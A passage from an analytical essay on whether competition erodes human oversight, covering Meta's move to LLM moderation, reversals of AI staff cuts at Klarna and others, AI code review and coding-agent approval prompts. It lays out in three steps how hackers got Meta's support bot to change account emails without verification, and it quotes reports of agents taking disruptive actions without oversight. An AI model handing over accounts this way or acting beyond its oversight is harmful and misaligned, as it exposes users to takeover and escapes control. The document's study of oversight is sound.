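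The inequality from the first section suggests which reviewers a platform will keep. If a reviewer earns $15 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each deletion, each review costs about 8 cents. If 9% of deletions are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of those, the platform pays about $2.30 for each mistake it corrects. Restoring a holiday photograph is probably worth less than that to the platform, but restoring the account of a shop that spends $500 a month on advertising is worth more. A platform that cares only about money would therefore keep people reviewing account appeals long after it had stopped using them to review single posts.

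### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software delete more videos without a human check. It expected more mistakes but accepted them rather than leave more harmful videos up. To limit the damage, it generally did not give strikes for videos that no person had reviewed.

According to its transparency reports, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share of appealed videos that YouTube reinstated rose from about 25% to about 50%. The number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled, from 41,000 to 161,000.

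Removals less than doubled while successful appeals quadrupled, which is good evidence that the software made more mistakes without people. Those figures don't give its error rate, because uploaders appealed only about 3% of the removals, and some of the rest were surely mistakes too.

In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back human reviewers because they made more precise decisions. YouTube had removed them because of a public health emergency, but the software performed poorly without them. No law required YouTube to bring them back, and doing so did not visibly hurt the company. This is weak evidence about today's software, however, because YouTube was using older classifiers, which were worse than LLMs at judging context.

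### Meta's switch to language models

Meta first moved away from automation. In January 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had produced "too many mistakes". Meta kept automatic scanning for illegal and severe content and relied more on user reports for the rest. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that this cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by half. It did this by deleting less, so it needed no extra reviewers.

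In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would let AI take the lead only where it had consistently outperformed the company's existing systems in all its tests. People would still write the rules, evaluate the AI and make the most serious decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. Meta did not promise that a person would decide appeals over single posts.

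In June the *Financial Times* reported a much faster change. According to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the planned share above 90% and says Meta had replaced the first half of review requests in 2025. If that date is right, much of the switch came before Meta publicly stated the condition the AI had to meet. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) describes a 90% cut in staff, but the *Financial Times* figure refers to tasks.

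Workers at contractors have been the first to lose their jobs. Infobae's *Meta elimina más de 700 empleos asociados al entrenamiento de modelos* (2026) reports that Covalen, a contractor in Dublin, planned to cut more than 700 jobs after about 400 cuts the previous November. About 500 of the workers labeled data that taught Meta's AI to apply its content rules, and one described the work as training the AI to replace them. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), Meta had also ended a contract in February, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

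In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had gone badly. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) relays their account of "skeleton teams", some cut to a half or a third of their former size. They said that the AI misread context, especially in languages other than English, and often deleted posts that should have stayed up. Because the AI works much faster than a person, each fault reached more users. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

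These employees were anonymous and had reason to dislike what was replacing their colleagues, but they were in a position to see the mistakes. In a paper on automated moderation, the Oversight Board (2024), an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, had already warned that a poor grasp of language and context leads platforms to delete both too much and too little.

### What Meta's test compared

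Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more real violations. If so, Meta is an unusually useful case for the claim that competition strips away human oversight, because its software already does the job better than the people it replaces.

Meta has not published how it ran the test, what counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and nobody outside the company has verified the result. The AI's accuracy may also vary widely between kinds of content. In an early test on sexual solicitation, Meta reported that the AI made over 60% fewer mistakes than its review teams. If the two tests are comparable, the AI must do worse than the 13% average on some other kinds of content, and perhaps worse than people.

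The test also compared AI working alone with people working alone, which doesn't settle whether a person should check the AI. Suppose people get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the AI gets 87 wrong, which is 13% fewer. Suppose also that people are equally likely to err on the posts the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. If a reviewer decides every case again and the reviewer's answer stands, the reviewer corrects about 78 of the AI's mistakes but adds about 91 new ones, bringing the total back to 100.

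Suppose instead that he reviews only appeals. Users contest 60 of the 1,000 decisions, and 30 of those 60 are wrong. He corrects 27 mistakes and makes three new ones, so the total falls from 87 to 63. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still reduce errors if he is assigned the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Real appeals may be harder than average, so the gain could be smaller. But Meta's figures, even if they are accurate, are a reason to stop using people only for routine decisions, not for appeals.

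Meta also judges its software against human decisions. For its *precision metric*, human labelers decide whether a sample of enforcement decisions was correct, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. Heise adds that the company trained its LLMs partly on past human decisions in appeals. If Meta keeps too few experienced reviewers, it will find it harder to tell whether the AI still outperforms them. Catalini and colleagues predict this shrinking supply of expert checkers in their economic model.

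### Counting wrongful removals

Meta's published figures don't show the collapse that its employees described. In the third quarter of 2025, precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Wrong removals on Instagram fell from up to 13 in 100 to about eight while AI took over more of the work.

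That is evidence in Meta's favor, but it has gaps. The metric covers most but not all enforcement actions, and a global average could hide a decline in smaller languages. It also covers the months before the *Guardian*'s report, so it cannot rule out a later decline. A platform can also raise its precision by deleting only the most obvious violations.

Precision does not measure how many violations the platform leaves up, and one outside test found many. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram in January and February 2026. According to Israel National News' *New ADL report reveals* (2026), Instagram removed 19 of them and said it lacked the capacity to review 20 of the reports. The league itself chose the items and judged that they broke the rules. The test also came before the March announcement, so it is better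 evidence of understaffing than of poor AI moderation.

The most widely quoted figures on wrongful removals come from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It reportedly counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025. The comparable figure for the first half of 2026 is 514, according to Infobae. Press reports gave 657 for Meta, which Infobae says is the total for all platforms.

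People reported these cases to one organization, so the count goes up when more users hear of that organization or when Meta makes more mistakes. Not every case was a mistake or the work of AI. Meta replied that most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules (Arab48, 2026).

The count is also tiny compared with Meta's own estimate of its errors. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) reports more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Those are mostly single posts, and losing an account is much worse, but several hundred cases cannot show whether the total is rising or falling.

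One detail in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) does support the employees' point about speed: a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a very brief part of late 2025. A single tired reviewer could not have caused an increase that large.

### Appeals that nobody answers

Meta's appeals process was weak before LLMs took over. Hamit (2026) writes in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals for users between 2021 and 2025, and that nearly half got no response. In Repro Uncensored's 2026 cases, only 98 of 296 appeals had a documented answer, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of those answers. The two groups collected their cases differently, so the figures don't show that the response rate fell.

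Meta says that people still decide account appeals. But Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason, and that users often cannot appeal or cannot work out how to. Human review of appeals does little for users who cannot submit one. The Board wants platforms to tell users whether AI played a part in a penalty, and it also recommended human review of difficult appeals.

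When the March plan came out, the Board's co-chairs saw possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, also urged Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones.

Meta also has AI handle some account support. In 2026, hackers tricked its support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, Hutchinson reports. Meta still went ahead with its moderation plans after the incident.

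### How other platforms compare

The figures below are older than Meta's, and most come from the companies' own reports and statements. X, formerly Twitter, gave its staffing numbers to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. They compare October 2022, when Elon Musk bought the company, with May 2023. Musk reported the fall in X's advertising.

| | Human reviewers | Automation | Users | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
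| TikTok | Put hundreds of UK jobs at risk in August 2025 | Over 85% of removals | 200 million a month in Europe in 2025 | Does not publish audited figures |
| YouTube | Brought reviewers back in 2020 | Software flags most removed videos first | Over 2 billion a month | $36.1 billion in 2024, up from $31.5 billion in 2023 |
| X | Employed moderators fell from 107 to 51, contractors from 2,613 to 2,305 | Uses both software and people | EU users fell from about 106 million to 95 million a month between 2024 and early 2025 | Down by about half by July 2023 |
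| Bluesky | Grew from 25 to about 100 in 2024 | Mostly for spam and fake accounts | Accounts grew from 2.9 million to 25.9 million in 2024 | None |

No platform in the table visibly fell behind its competitors because it kept human reviewers. Bluesky, a small rival to X, hired moderators as it gained users, while X cut its own moderators and lost advertisers and European users.

This does not prove that reviewers win customers. X also changed its rules and restored banned accounts, and its owner's posts put advertisers off. Bluesky grew largely because people were leaving X, and it hired in response to the influx. Bluesky carries no advertising, so its growth in accounts is not evidence of profit either.

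TikTok fits the competition claim better, because it has competed strongly with Meta and YouTube while automating most removals. But it won its users with short videos and a recommendation system that kept them watching. People choose a platform for its videos and the friends who use it, and few know who reviews its posts. Competition for users therefore puts little pressure on a platform to keep or drop human reviewers.

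Advertisers might care more. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* warns them that faster automated decisions could put their ads beside harmful posts and make account decisions harder to predict. In the inequality, advertisers who leave would raise L for harmful posts that stay up, but would raise it much less for harmless posts that the platform removes.

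### Cost, rivalry and law

People familiar with Meta's plans told the *Financial Times* that the switch would save billions of dollars and help pay for the company's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the motive and cites quality. Both could be motives, since software that costs less and makes fewer mistakes is attractive for either reason. The moderation cuts came amid a wider plan to shrink many teams by 60%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*.

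Meta could have afforded to keep its reviewers. Its operating profit in 2024 was about $69 billion. If the switch saves $3 billion a year (an illustrative figure for "billions"), keeping the reviewers would have cost about 4% of that profit, too little to force Meta to shrink or replace them. Cost-cutting by a dominant firm, helped by better software, explains the change more simply than the threat of losing users to a rival with fewer moderators.

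Rivalry may still have played an indirect part. Meta is spending enormous sums to keep up with other AI developers, and money it saves on moderators can go toward that. Competition in AI could therefore remove oversight in social media, even if no platform won users by dismissing reviewers. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, reported that competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others was one reason for a related change, Meta's use of AI to assess the risks of new product features. The evidence that competition affected content moderation itself is thinner, and Meta would have saved the same billions without any rivals in social media.

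In India, a change in the law left platforms less time for human review. From February 2026, amended rules cut the time they have to remove unlawful content after a government notice from 36 hours to two, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026). ABP Live's *India Now Second Only To Indonesia In Meta's Content Restrictions* (2026) gives the new limit as three hours. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months. The company said most were items it had to block proactively, including identical copies of other content.

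Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, says Meta connected its systems to the government's portal so that orders take effect without staff review, according to ABP Live. Meta has not confirmed this. If it is true, a legal deadline removed human review, as the race for stale quotes does on a stock exchange, except that every platform in the country faces the same deadline.

### The European rule on complaints

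The EU's Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can remove human oversight from moderation. When a platform deletes a post, disables an account or rejects a report about somebody else's post, Article 20 gives the person affected at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Software can still make the original decision alone, but Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

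It is sensible to require a person here. In the worked example above, a reviewer was useful because they reviewed appeals, and the rule leaves routine decisions to machines. The rule also goes further than Meta's own promise because it covers complaints about single posts. Nearly every platform except the smallest must comply, so keeping these reviewers doesn't put a platform at a disadvantage in Europe unless a rival breaks the rule or satisfies it with a nominal reviewer.

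The wording allows nominal review because, like the American laws against using AI as the "sole basis" for refusing treatment, it sets no minimum time for a review. A reviewer also needs more information than the original post. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their complaints or attach evidence. Meta denied that it had broken the law.

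The act also requires platforms to send the Commission a statement of reasons for each restriction, which the Commission adds to a public Transparency Database. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. In principle, anyone can use the database to compare how much platforms rely on automation.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analyzed 156 million entries from the first two months of the DSA Transparency Database. Platforms used automation to detect and decide most cases. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X claimed to use no automation. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci) checked 353 million entries from eight platforms against the platforms' own transparency reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, and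 X's was the worst.

Facebook and Instagram were inconsistent too, reporting heavy automation in one place and no fully automated decisions in the other. Both statements could be true if Meta calls a decision "partially automated" whenever people wrote the rule or trained the software. The label would then cover both posts that a reviewer studied for five minutes and posts that no person ever saw. A researcher could not use that column of the database to find out how far Meta's switch to LLMs had removed people from decisions in Europe.

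## Companies that replaced staff with AI and reversed course

Some companies that replaced staff with AI have since hired people again or cancelled further cuts. A customer who argues with a chatbot for half an hour knows that the service was bad, whereas few social media users know who reviews their posts. If the customer leaves or warns her friends, the company loses money, which raises L, the firm's own loss per error in the first section's inequality. Reputation could protect human staff without any law, provided that customers notice the bad service, blame the company for it and can switch to another company.

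Replacing workers does not always remove oversight, however. A call-center employee who only answers questions about payment dates provides no check on the chatbot that replaces him, but one who can also cancel a fee that the system charged by mistake gives customers a way to appeal. Rehiring staff therefore restores oversight only if they can change the system's decisions.

In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years because its AI quality-control tools had performed worse than expected, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. The engineers helped find defects and investigate problems, which is closer to oversight than what most call-center staff do. Ford has not said that it had dismissed them all because of AI, so this is not a simple case of firing and rehiring.

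### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay later or in installments. It froze most hiring outside engineering in 2023, and in February 2024 it said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). It expected the chatbot to add about $40 million a year to profit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service. He said customers should always know they could speak to a person, and that Klarna was hiring again. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, which relays the interview, reports that the new program had only two human agents at the time. Klarna planned to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app,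 who would work remotely and log in when needed.

Customer complaints seem to have contributed to Klarna's decision. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* links the decision to declining service and dissatisfied customers. Yet that same month, Klarna reported that satisfaction had held steady and that customer service costs had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years (CX Dive, 2025). Both accounts could be true if the chatbot handled routine questions well and difficult ones badly, because an average satisfaction score would mostly reflect the routine ones.

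Klarna returned only a little of the work to people, and the AI's share kept growing. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025). In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna said its total workforce had shrunk by 49% since 2022. In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said he expected it to fall from about 3,000 people to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because Klarna would not replace people who left (Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*).

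The consumer, revenue and profit figures below come from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The service costs come from a release that Klarna (2026) published with those results. The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active consumers | 111 million | 120 million |
| Revenue | $823 million | $1,042 million |
| Net result | $53 million loss | $9 million profit |
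| Customer service and operations | $51 million | $58 million |
| Service and operations, as a share of revenue | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Service and operations, per active consumer | $0.46 | $0.48 |

After Klarna began hiring people again, its quarterly spending on service and operations rose by two cents per consumer. The increase could reflect more human agents, but that spending also covers other operations, and consumers were using Klarna more. Returning to the old way of working would probably have cost far more.

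Klarna did not visibly lose customers, either. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 122 million, 7% more than a year earlier, although it made a net loss of $65 million that quarter. Klarna (2026) says it wins new customers mainly through the shops that offer its payment methods. A shopper who sees Klarna at the checkout may never have dealt with its customer service, so a bad reputation for service could be slow to reduce customer numbers.

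Klarna's shares have done much worse. They closed at $13.63 before the third-quarter results, about a third of the $40 investors paid at its stock market listing in September 2025, according to *Klarna-Aktie* (2026). They fell 21% in one day in August 2026, when Klarna cut its forecasts for sales volume and revenue, blaming currency movements, weak German retail sales and an accounting change. None of these explanations involves chatbots, and Klarna had returned to human agents before the listing.

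A rough calculation shows why Klarna might bring people back for difficult cases only. Its revenue is about $34 a year per active consumer. Suppose a conversation with a person costs $5 more than one with the chatbot, and a customer who leaves would otherwise have stayed for three years. Even if Klarna counts all $102 of that revenue as lost, paying for a person is worthwhile only if the chatbot would drive away more than about one customer in 20. The chatbot is unlikely to drive away that many customers who ask about a payment date, but it might if they are disputing a missing refund.

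### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts faster and more completely than Klarna. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls to staff by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, accepted that it still needed the 45 jobs, and let the staff keep them, move to other roles or leave.

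Even the bank's own figure only weakly supported the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per person each working day, which would fill a day only if the calls were long.

The union and the law forced the bank to defend the cuts, and the bot's poor performance made that hard. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The rising number of calls was therefore a legal problem for the bank as well as a service problem. Under weaker dismissal rules, the bank might have kept the cuts and left customers waiting.

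The bank reversed its decision within weeks, too soon to tell whether bad service would have driven customers away. Competition didn't force the cuts. If each employee cost A$100,000 a year, all 45 would have cost A$4.5 million, or less than 0.05% of the bank's annual profit of about A$10 billion. The staff answered customers' calls, and nothing in the dispute suggests that their job was to check the bot. Their return is evidence that the bank had overestimated its software, but not that the bank restored human oversight.

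### Meta's Project OT

Meta reversed course before making most of its planned cuts. In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan for AI agents to do much of the staff's daily work, supervised by smaller groups of people. Reuters revealed the plan in August from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarizes the Reuters findings. Meta confirmed the 60% figure but said it applied to scenarios for certain teams, and that it had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company.

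Meta planned one round of layoffs for May and another for November. On May 19, hours before the first, Zuckerberg stopped the planning for the second. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved another 7,000 people into AI roles that week.

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Staff were already in open revolt, and some investors doubted that Meta's spending on AI would pay off, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The share of staff with a favorable view of the company fell from 74% to 55% in a half-yearly survey. The technology was also disappointing. Infrastructure teams reported signs of unreliability in March, and an internal post in April warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", TechSpot reports.

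The best-known productivity figures come from a June post by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, but new or improved features that reached users had risen only 36%. Because the post dates from June, managers may not have had these figures in this form when Zuckerberg made his decision. According to other internal posts, major technical and security incidents were up 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them was up 70%.

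Incidents at Meta rose 40% while code changes rose 220%, so there were fewer than half as many incidents per change as before. But each incident took about 21% more staff time. People may review AI-written code as well as they ever did and still fall behind because there is so much more of it.

Project OT is therefore better evidence about oversight than Klarna's call center, because engineers can reject a code change or stop an agent, and the plan would have left fewer of them to do it. Cancelling the November layoffs kept some of these engineers at Meta, but it did not by itself give them time to check the agents. TechSpot reports that by the end of May, layoffs and transfers had already cut some engineering units by as much as 30%.

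Meta also kept much of the plan. By June, at least 11 units had reorganized into "pods" of three to five people, meant to replace teams of 10 to 20. Meta later paused software that recorded employees' keystrokes to train AI, and let some engineers return to their old teams. Zuckerberg promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. That does not rule out smaller cuts this year or larger ones in 2027. In July he told staff that agents had not improved as fast as he expected, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, but he still expected benefits within three to six months.

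Competition may have influenced the original plan. Meta's executives had admired startups in Asia that built their organizations around AI. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, has a hunch that Zuckerberg feared a smaller company would outperform Meta, as Facebook had outperformed Myspace. That fear could have led Meta to change itself before a competitor displaced it. But Gergely also writes that Meta faced no obvious competitive threat. It was reporting record revenue and profits, so it had not lost business by employing too many people.

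### The Instagram support bot

In June 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over about 20,000 Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. The attack needed little technical skill:

1. The hacker asked the bot to replace the email address on someone else's account with a different one.
2. The bot made the change without proof that the request came from the owner.
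3. The hacker could then use the new address to reset the password and take control of the account.

No person had to approve the new address, so the bot could give an account away. This failure is more directly about oversight than most reversals in customer service, because an employee with the power to refuse the change could have stopped it. But Meta could also have used an automatic safeguard, as Knight Capital could have. A rule that sent a code to the old address before the bot could change it would have blocked many of the attacks.

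It is unclear from the published accounts of Project OT whether Meta took this power away from the bot, added a software check or gave the decision to a person. The breach cannot explain why Zuckerberg dropped the November layoffs, because it happened weeks later. The embarrassment also did not stop Meta from replacing its content moderators. Users whose friends are on Instagram may stay even if they no longer trust its support.

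### How common are reversals?

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Meta are a selected sample, because some outcomes are less likely to be reported. A company that replaces its call center without trouble has little reason to publicize it a year later, and one that rehires staff may prefer not to mention it. Klarna had boasted about its chatbot, and a union publicized Commonwealth Bank's mistake. The sample also leaves out companies that never made the cuts, such as Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores and has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. Ingka kept around 8,500 jobs and retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers, according to *AI Layoffs Backfire*.

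In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% said their organization had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of gains from AI or automation, and had later rehired for the same role. Of these managers, 40% said AI could not replace the former employee's knowledge of the organization, 38% said the work needed more human oversight or quality control than expected, and 35% said productivity had risen less than expected.

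The 32% is a share of all the managers, including those whose organizations had made no cuts. The share of organizations that reversed a cut after making one would be 80% if 40% of all the organizations had cut a role because of AI, but only 50% if 64% had. An organization that dismissed a hundred people and rehired one would also count as having reversed course. Robert Half earns its money by finding staff for employers, so it has an interest in the result.

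The answers about oversight are the most relevant to the competition claim. About 12% of managers (38% of 32%) reported a rehire made at least partly because of a need for oversight or quality control. But that answer doesn't separate oversight from quality control, and a manager could give it whether or not the new employee has the authority to overrule the system.

*AI Layoffs Backfire* also reports a CNBC claim that about half of the companies that replaced employees with AI later had to make a costly reversal. The figure covers the right group, companies that actually replaced staff, but because it is secondhand, it is weak support for a general rate. It also doesn't distinguish partial reversals from full ones. Klarna would count as a reversal, although its AI was doing the work of more people six months after the announcement than at the start of that year.

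## Human review at software companies and AI developers

Software companies have a formal check on new code, called code review. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it and can approve it, comment on it or ask for a new version. Once the change passes, the developer merges it into the company's code. A company that requires a colleague's approval before every merge has a human in the loop.

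If ten developers each submit 20 pull requests a month and each review takes half an hour, the team spends 100 hours a month on review. If AI lets each developer submit 40, review takes 200 hours, which is more than a full-time job. Finished changes wait in a queue because AI speeds up writing code but people still review it at the same pace. In the first section's inequality, w (the cost of delay) therefore rises with the volume of code, even if the error rate stays the same.

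### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a medium-sized company that makes customer-support software, using records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limiting how much anyone used them.

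The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably explains much of this rise but not all of it. When He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with their coworkers in the same month, they put the gain at about 1.5 times. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

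Code review changed a great deal over the same period.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A reviewer's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People were reviewing more code in April 2026 than in early 2025, although the percentages don't show it. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so for every 100 in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. Of these, based on the table's figures, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

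The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. These silent approvals are a warning sign of nominal oversight but don't prove it, because reviewers may have read some of the pull requests carefully.

The available measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. If human reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes, reverts should have gone up once a third of the changes went without human review. Either the human reviewers had caught few such mistakes, or the AI reviewers were now catching them. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. They see no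 sign of a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out a slower one.

The company had a reason to cut human review, because AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes by itself.

The case shows a change within one company, but not that a competitor forced it. The chief technology officer set a target for the number of merged changes, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them, and a monopolist could have set the same target. The company is also anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether it won customers by shipping more code.

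Other companies seem to be under similar strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, and suggests that rising volume pushes teams to use AI for review. The survey does not show that AI review solves the volume problem. One reason may be that AI comments also need checking, and 89% of respondents said they checked them. Between 39% and 46% used AI to draft review comments that a person then handled, while 13% to 23% let AI comment on its own.

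### Letting coding agents act without approval

Code review comes after the work is done, but coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can do damage while they work, for example by deleting files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action.

As users gained experience, many stopped approving each of the agent's actions and instead monitored its work. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, the study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong.

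Users who kept the prompts approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in Anthropic's tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode, in which software, not the user, checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the cause, which is the loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

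Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage, and reading a prompt takes ten cents' worth of a developer's time. Reading the prompts is worthwhile for a user who catches 40% of dangerous commands, which prevents an average of 20 cents of damage per prompt, but not for one who catches 13.6%, which prevents about 7 cents. If the test resembles real work, the prompts were mostly nominal oversight, and removing them reduced safety less than it seems.

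In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. If that gain is real, a company that requires manual approval loses output. But the people who chose auto mode were probably already heavier users. Anthropic also ran auto mode's safety tests itself, and because it sells the product, it has an interest in agents that run for hours without stopping.

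The change also shows that oversight can disappear without a decision by the user's employer. A manager who had never thought about approval prompts could find in August that the team no longer had them because a supplier had changed a default.

### Did Amazon bring back senior sign-off?

In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, according to the *Financial Times* report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The Decoder's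 *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the requirement as a new rule.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it did not require junior and mid-level engineers to get this approval, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved code written by AI. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon traced the one incident involving AI to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information.

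Both accounts could be true if Treadwell announced a rule for his own teams that the company never adopted or soon dropped. The published evidence doesn't resolve the conflict between them, so Amazon is a poor example of a company restoring human review. If Amazon's explanation of the incident is right, having a senior engineer read AI-written code would not have prevented it. A sign-off rule would also have given more work to experienced reviewers, who were already in short supply in the study by He and colleagues.

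The episode does show that managers quickly reconsider oversight after an outage. An online shop that cannot take orders loses sales every minute, and everyone can see it, so the loss per error, L, is large and falls on the company.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The companies that build the most advanced AI compete fiercely and use their own systems heavily. They also have to decide whether to stop training or releasing a model they may be unable to control, which is a larger decision than whether to merge a code change.

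In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, so rivals at first copied Anthropic's caution, at least in their written policies.

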